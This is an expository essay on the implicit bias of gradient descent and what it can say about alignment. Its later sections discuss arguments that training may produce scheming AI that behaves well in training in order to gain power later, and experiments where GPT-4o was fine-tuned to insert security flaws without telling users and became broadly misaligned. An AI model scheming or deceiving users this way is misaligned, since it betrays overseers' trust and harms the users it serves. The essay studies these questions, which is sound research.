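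They also described the path that leads there. From a tiny start, gradient flow at depth 2 behaves like a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start at the zero matrix and find the direction in which the loss falls fastest.
2. Grow a rank-one matrix from that direction until the loss stops falling.
3. If the data do not yet fit, add the new direction that now lowers the loss fastest, and adjust the whole matrix at rank two.
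4. Continue in this way, raising the rank by one each time, until the data fit.

The timing is simplest when every entry is known. If the true matrix has an eigenvalue μ and training starts from α times the identity, the corresponding eigenvalue of the learned matrix stays near zero until about time log(1/α)/(2μ), then rises quickly to μ. If α is one millionth, eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1 appear at about times 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9. Between times 1.7 and 3.5, the learned matrix is approximately rank one. When some entries are hidden, training can fit all the known ones before the directions that grow later have emerged.

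The proof assumes starting values that shrink to zero and a single steepest direction at each stage. It is most complete for the first stage, since later stages need further assumptions about how the path approaches and leaves each intermediate solution. In experiments on 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3, with 30 per cent of the entries known, gradient descent's path came closer to the greedy path as the starting values shrank. Li and colleagues also found that at depth 3 or more, how closely the two paths match depends much less on how small the starting values are, which makes low rank more likely at the scales people use in practice.

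At depth 2 and ordinary starting scales, the result is only approximately low-rank. In *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) trained full-sized factors on 900 entries of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3. After a million steps, the singular values beyond the third were small but not zero. When they limited the size of the factors and put a trainable diagonal matrix between them, gradient descent found a solution of exactly rank 3 from every starting scale they tried. The new model can represent the same matrices as the old one, so the stronger bias comes from how the matrix is parameterised.

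These are all linear models, but Razin (2024) extended the low-rank result to some networks with polynomial non-linearities in a doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*. These networks correspond to factorisations of tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions, and each architecture has its own notion of rank. Razin also found that predictors of very low rank can fit standard image datasets, which matters because a bias towards low rank helps generalisation only if low-rank predictors suit the data.

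### Would random weights do as well?

All of this describes what gradient descent does, but another method might find equally good solutions. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so almost any method of finding a fit would work. A method called guess and check tests this directly. It draws all the weights at random and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly. Repeating this gives a random sample of the fits, chosen without gradients.

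The method is extremely slow. Random guessing would get all 16 binary labels right about once in 65,536 attempts, and each further example doubles the number of attempts needed. Experiments therefore use very small training sets.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent with gradient-free methods, including guess and check. They found comparable test accuracy when there were few training examples, and concluded that the bias behind generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

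Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to a poor choice of initial weights. With each method, they trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the initial weights evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, gradient descent scored 83.6 per cent on new images and guess and check scored 82.8. With standard initial weights, which are smaller, gradient descent scored 96.3 per cent.

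The reason is related to how the margin grows. Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first fits the data. The gradients are tiny too, so training nearly stops while the margin is still small. Smaller weights don't help guess and check, because rescaling a layer of these networks does not change which class they predict.

Gradient descent has a clear advantage here, but the random networks also do far better than chance. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this task, and gradient descent gains 46 points over that, while the random networks gain about 33. The architecture must account for the random networks' gain, since they have no training process.

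Peleg and Hein then varied the networks' width and depth. Making them wider improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Making them deeper hurt both methods to a similar degree, which suggests that the architecture is responsible for the harm. They confirmed the main results with two other kinds of network, but only for two-class problems with few examples.

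### Proofs about random networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random fits can generalise without any help from an optimiser. They consider a large ReLU network of width W and depth D, and draw its weights evenly from all settings within a fixed range that fit n training examples to a given precision. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, matches the true rule closely everywhere. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network misses the required precision is then at most of the order of

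wdWD / n,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output. The large network has about W²D weights. If wd is much smaller than W, the bound can therefore become useful with far fewer examples than weights.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. A small network can be built into the large one by setting the biases of the spare units low enough that they always output zero. Their outgoing weights then have no effect and can take any value. The remaining weights can also vary a little without changing the output much. Each small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of weight settings of the large one, all of which generalise.

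Fewer bad settings fit the training data as examples are added. A network that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, of fitting 100 random examples. For 1,000 examples the chance is below 1 in 10⁴⁵. Bad settings far outnumber good ones, but with enough examples nearly all the bad ones fail to fit.

An earlier proof by Buzaglo and colleagues covered weights restricted to a discrete set of values and data without noise. Madhow and Wang allow continuous weights and some wrong labels, but their guarantee weakens quickly as the share of wrong labels grows. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly Wε, where W is the network's width. With 1 per cent of labels wrong, the bound is uninformative once the network is about 100 units wide.

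The theorem is compatible with Peleg and Hein's experiments. It gives conditions under which random networks do well, but gradient descent may still do better on the same data. Whether the conditions hold depends on the data, so anyone applying the theorem has to know or assume that a small network can explain the data.

Madhow and Wang also cite a theoretical study by Alexander and colleagues (2025), which makes the comparison in matrix factorisation, with and without non-linear activations. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check generalises worse as the factors get wider, and that gradient descent outperforms it in this setting. They also proved that guess and check improves as the factorisation gets deeper.

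A likely reason is that the entries of a product of two very wide random matrices are almost independent, so matching the known entries reveals little about the hidden ones. In a product of many random matrices, one singular value tends to dominate. Most deep factorisations are therefore close to rank one before any training, so a random fit has low rank without needing gradient descent to produce it.

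As in the image experiments, gradient descent has the advantage in wide models. Depth had opposite effects in the two settings, with deeper random networks doing worse on images. A tendency towards rank one helps when the hidden matrix has low rank, but the corresponding tendency in a deep image classifier may not suit the images.

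## What the results can say about aligned behaviour

Suppose developers train an AI system to be honest, and two policies would earn the same score on every training example. The honest policy tells the truth everywhere. The deceptive one tells the truth during training, in pursuit of some other goal, and stops when lying would serve that goal better. The training objective favours neither, so which one developers get depends on the inductive bias of training.

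Organisations that fund alignment research treat this as an open question. In its agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks which optimisers and architectures most favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. Schmidt Sciences' agenda *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes the general problem as underspecification. Many solutions satisfy the objective on the training data, and training may favour one that fails when conditions change. The agenda asks why models reach particular solutions and which theoretical predictions about inductive bias hold in practice.

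### The argument that training favours scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" for a model's performing well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Many authors call this deceptive alignment. The argument for expecting it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different scheming models fit the training data. If good performance helps a model to gain power later, then a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well. Without that motive, a model performs well only if its goal is close to what training rewards.
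2. Among the models that fit, training selects according to how numerous each kind is, how simple it is, or how easily gradient descent can reach it.
3. Schemers do well by these standards, so training is likely to produce one.

The first premise depends on scheming being a good strategy, which Carlsmith doubts in some cases. Training might keep changing a model's goals even while it schemes, and the model might never get a chance to seize power.

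The best-known argument about selection by simplicity comes from a talk by Hubinger (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?* In this argument, a model consists of knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Any model that does well on hard tasks needs the first two, so the models differ mainly in the goal. An aligned model has to store what its developers want, or a reliable pointer to it, whereas a schemer can store something as short as "collect gold coins" and work out what the developers want while running. The schemer therefore has a shorter description, and the difference grows as the developers' wishes get more complicated.

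If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, a schemer whose description is 10 bits shorter than an aligned model's is about 1,000 times as likely. Hubinger doesn't know whether the real gap is nearer to 10 bits or 10,000. A schemer is also slower, because it has to work out when to act as if it were aligned. Hubinger expects this to do little to prevent scheming, because networks only just large enough to fit their training data often generalise worst, so developers will not want to strongly favour models that use less computation.

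Carlsmith disagrees about which of these two effects is larger. Both kinds of model need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a schemer avoids only the need to connect those concepts to its goal. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs this advantage. Carlsmith also complains that such arguments are often vague about what simplicity means and how gradient descent selects for it.

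The argument from the path of training starts with a model that has picked up a rough goal, such as collecting gold coins in the current task, and later learns how its training works. Gradient descent could then correct the goal gradually, or it could extend the goal indefinitely into the future. A model with the extended goal has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so Hubinger argues that this one change brings the best available performance. After that, the content of the goal no longer affects the score, so gradient descent puts little pressure on it to change.

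But gradient descent cannot jump to a distant solution, and Carlsmith points out that a partial move towards scheming might bring no improvement for the gradient to follow. Earlier training has also pushed the model towards the intended goal, so that goal may be closer than any scheming one.

Hubinger concludes that deception is the default outcome. Carlsmith puts its probability at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods. Neither derives his view from a theorem about training. Hubinger says that we understand the inductive biases of machine learning poorly, and he relies partly on evidence for the volume hypothesis that now looks more mixed.

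### Counting functions and counting weights

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. Each problem has 19,999 conceivable answers. A function drawn at random from those that fit the 992 examples would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts. Trained networks do generalise to new problems, so gradient descent does not draw at random from these functions.

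Belrose and Pope infer that the number of possible schemers is no evidence about what training produces. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

The result of a count also depends on what we count. A 2026 post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole circle. The proportion of schemers could similarly vary depending on whether we count goals, functions or weight settings. Instead of counting, the post recommends studying how training selects models.

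Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay argue that we should count weight settings instead, because simple functions correspond to far more of them than complicated functions do. Madhow and Wang's theorem supports this in one case. It shows that if a small network can explain the data, most weight settings that fit the data generalise. Counting weight settings therefore does not necessarily predict overfitting, and the addition example does not refute this approach.

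This keeps the method usable, but no one has used it to show that schemers occupy more of the weight space than honest models. Madhow and Wang's theorem cannot show this either, because it concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data. A schemer would also answer those correctly, so it would qualify as a network that generalises in the theorem's sense.

For the same reason, the success of deep learning is only weak evidence against scheming. To strengthen it, someone would have to find a property that training favours and schemers lack. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest two. The first is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Researchers could test this claim about implicit bias, although a smooth function of the pixels in an image is very different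 from a smooth function of a model's situation. The second is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. This suggestion looks weaker now that language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### What a theorem could put in place of counting

Implicit bias theory could replace the premise about selection. We would derive which model training selects instead of counting models or guessing which is simplest.

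Hubinger gives an example simple enough to try this on. A network learns to separate two classes of object that differ in both shape and colour, so it could fit the training data equally well using either feature. When the colours are swapped, the network classifies by colour.

In a linear version, the input has one number for shape and one for colour, and colour has the larger values. Positive objects are (1, 3) and negative objects are (−1, −3). By the maximum-margin theorem, the weights tend to the direction (1, 3). An object with the positive class's shape and the negative class's colour, (1, −3), scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the classifier goes by colour. If the training set also includes that object, labelled positive, the shortest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1 are (1, 0), and colour no longer has any effect.

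One well-chosen example changes what the classifier relies on, and the theorem predicts the change exactly. Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. A reply beneath Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this.

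The linear prediction is possible because we know how large each feature is. To do the same for scheming, we would have to compare the smallest weights with which a given network can carry out an honest policy with the smallest weights for a deceptive policy at the same margin. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model. The theorems order solutions by weight norm or rank, and we don't yet know how to translate a difference in goals into a difference in either.

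Even with that translation, the answer might change with the optimiser, since Adam and gradient descent maximise different margins. Training a non-linear network may also stop at a KKT point with a smaller margin than the best one, and in matrix factorisation no norm describes the selected solution. Some researchers who study how language models generalise accept that "inductive bias" usually refers to something much lower-level than scheming, and they prefer to measure the broad tendencies directly.

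### How language-model training differs

The margin theorems assume that the model can fit its training data without error, but nobody can predict text that well. Suppose "yes" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time and "no" follows it the other 30 per cent. The logistic loss is lowest when the score for "yes" is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The score therefore settles at a finite value, whereas the margin theorems describe what happens as scores grow without limit.

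A large network could memorise what follows a long passage that occurs only once, which would make the data separable. But developers usually stop training long before the loss on most text is close to zero. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can come closer to the theorems' conditions if it repeats each example many times. Even then, the margin converges so slowly that a short run may end far from the limit.

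Many developers use weight decay, which stops the weights from growing indefinitely. The result of training then reflects the weight decay as well as the implicit bias of gradient descent.

Reinforcement learning departs further from the theorems, which assume a fixed set of examples. A language model in reinforcement learning produces the answers it then learns from, so its training data change as it does. UK AISI lists extending existing theory to this case as an open problem. It also describes a "significant gap" between typical training and the theoretical models of it, and asks for better explanations of momentum, batch sizes and normalisation layers.

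Language models may still have an implicit bias, but the theorems do not establish what it is. Any claim that large-margin or low-rank solutions favour honesty would need separate evidence.

### A proof that the selected network is fragile

Researchers have proved that, in at least one setting, gradient flow selects a network with an unwanted property even though better networks exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer.

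Their data come in k clusters, and all points in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin, where d is the number of input dimensions, and point in nearly perpendicular directions. The points in each cluster follow a normal distribution around its centre. The number of clusters must be small relative to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, exactly perpendicular centres and a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, the condition allows up to 26 clusters.

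Frei and colleagues consider a two-layer ReLU network that trains by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. If the loss falls low enough for Lyu and Li's theorem to apply, the weights tend in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the training set, every such KKT point has two properties:

- It classifies new inputs well, however wide the network is, as long as the number of training examples is at least about k, up to logarithmic factors.
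- A change much smaller than √d can flip its answer on a new input, although another two-layer network exists that only a change of order √d would fool.

The same small change works on different inputs and on different trained networks. The clusters are far apart, so a network could fit the data without being fragile. Extra width does not help, because it allows a robust network to exist but does not make gradient flow converge to one.

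The result on fragile networks is the closest the theorems come to the alignment question. A fragile network and a robust one both do well in training and on ordinary tests, and the theory shows which of them training produces. This is possible because fragility can be defined geometrically, by how far an input must move before the network's answer changes. Scheming has no such definition yet. The proof also depends heavily on the data being clustered, so it does not show that gradient descent always produces fragile networks.

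### A Bayesian case for simpler but wrong solutions

*You Are What You Eat* argues that training could favour a misaligned solution even when the aligned one fits the data better. The argument comes from singular learning theory, which applies Bayesian statistics to models such as neural networks, in which many weight settings can produce the same behaviour. The theory starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings and updates it on the training data. The probability of a region of weights then depends on how well its best point fits the data and how much of the space around that point fits nearly as well.

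Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has an average loss that is higher by Δℓ than that of a complex, aligned one. Let Δλ be the amount by which the aligned solution is more complex. The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, which is lower for solutions in broad, flat regions of the loss. After n training examples, the log-odds in favour of the misaligned solution are approximately

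Δλ · log n − n · Δℓ.

If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.01, the log-odds at 1,000 examples are 69 − 10 = 59, which strongly favours the misaligned solution. The two solutions are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, and the aligned one is more probable beyond that. If both fit equally well, Δℓ is zero and more data only increase the odds of the simpler one.

A theorem about gradient descent describes how the weights move from their starting point under a particular update rule. The Bayesian formula compares whole regions of weights and includes no starting point, path or optimiser, so it is closer to the volume hypothesis than to the margin theorems. *You Are What You Eat* acknowledges that stochastic gradient descent need not find the most probable weights. To apply the formula to training, it assumes that the solutions that gradient descent favours change over time much as the Bayesian probabilities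 change with more data. It also assumes for illustration that the misaligned solution is the simpler one, though Hubinger and Carlsmith could not settle whether it is.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

Experiments on language models can test which of two generalisations training selects, even when no theorem predicts the result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before could also have fitted the training data, so the broad change looks like an effect of inductive bias.

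A very simple change to the weights can produce emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced a small version of the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They used LoRA adapters, which freeze the original weights and add a trainable low-rank matrix to some of the weight matrices. Rank-one adapters on just nine layers were enough. This does not show that gradient descent prefers low-rank changes, because the adapters allow no others.

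*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested a version of the idea that training favours the broad change because it needs a smaller change in the weights. It did so by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5 on insecure code, with penalties of varying strength on how far they moved. With no penalty, only 0.12 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Stronger penalties kept the weights closer to their original values, but broad misalignment stayed near zero and the model lost its tendency to write insecure code.

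The paper therefore attributes the difference to rank. In its account, full fine-tuning can build a separate mechanism for insecure code, while a low-rank adapter has to reuse a misaligned persona that the model already contains. Some other training data are close enough to that persona to produce broad misalignment with either method. The norm experiment used a single random seed, so it is only weak evidence against a simple norm explanation. If this account is right, the deciding factor is a limit that the developers set through their choice of training method, so it did not have to come from gradient descent.

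The starting model also seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could use a model's internal activations on the test questions, measured before fine-tuning, to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried to reach a better solution by varying the learning rate during training. They tested 29 schedules on one model and one dataset, and report no run that had better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss.

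This dependence on the starting point resembles the behaviour in the least-squares theorem more than that in the margin theorem for linear classifiers. The resemblance is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that a fine-tuned language model ends at the fit nearest to its starting weights.

Small details of the data can also distort the results of these experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in response length was much of the reason a few aligned examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.
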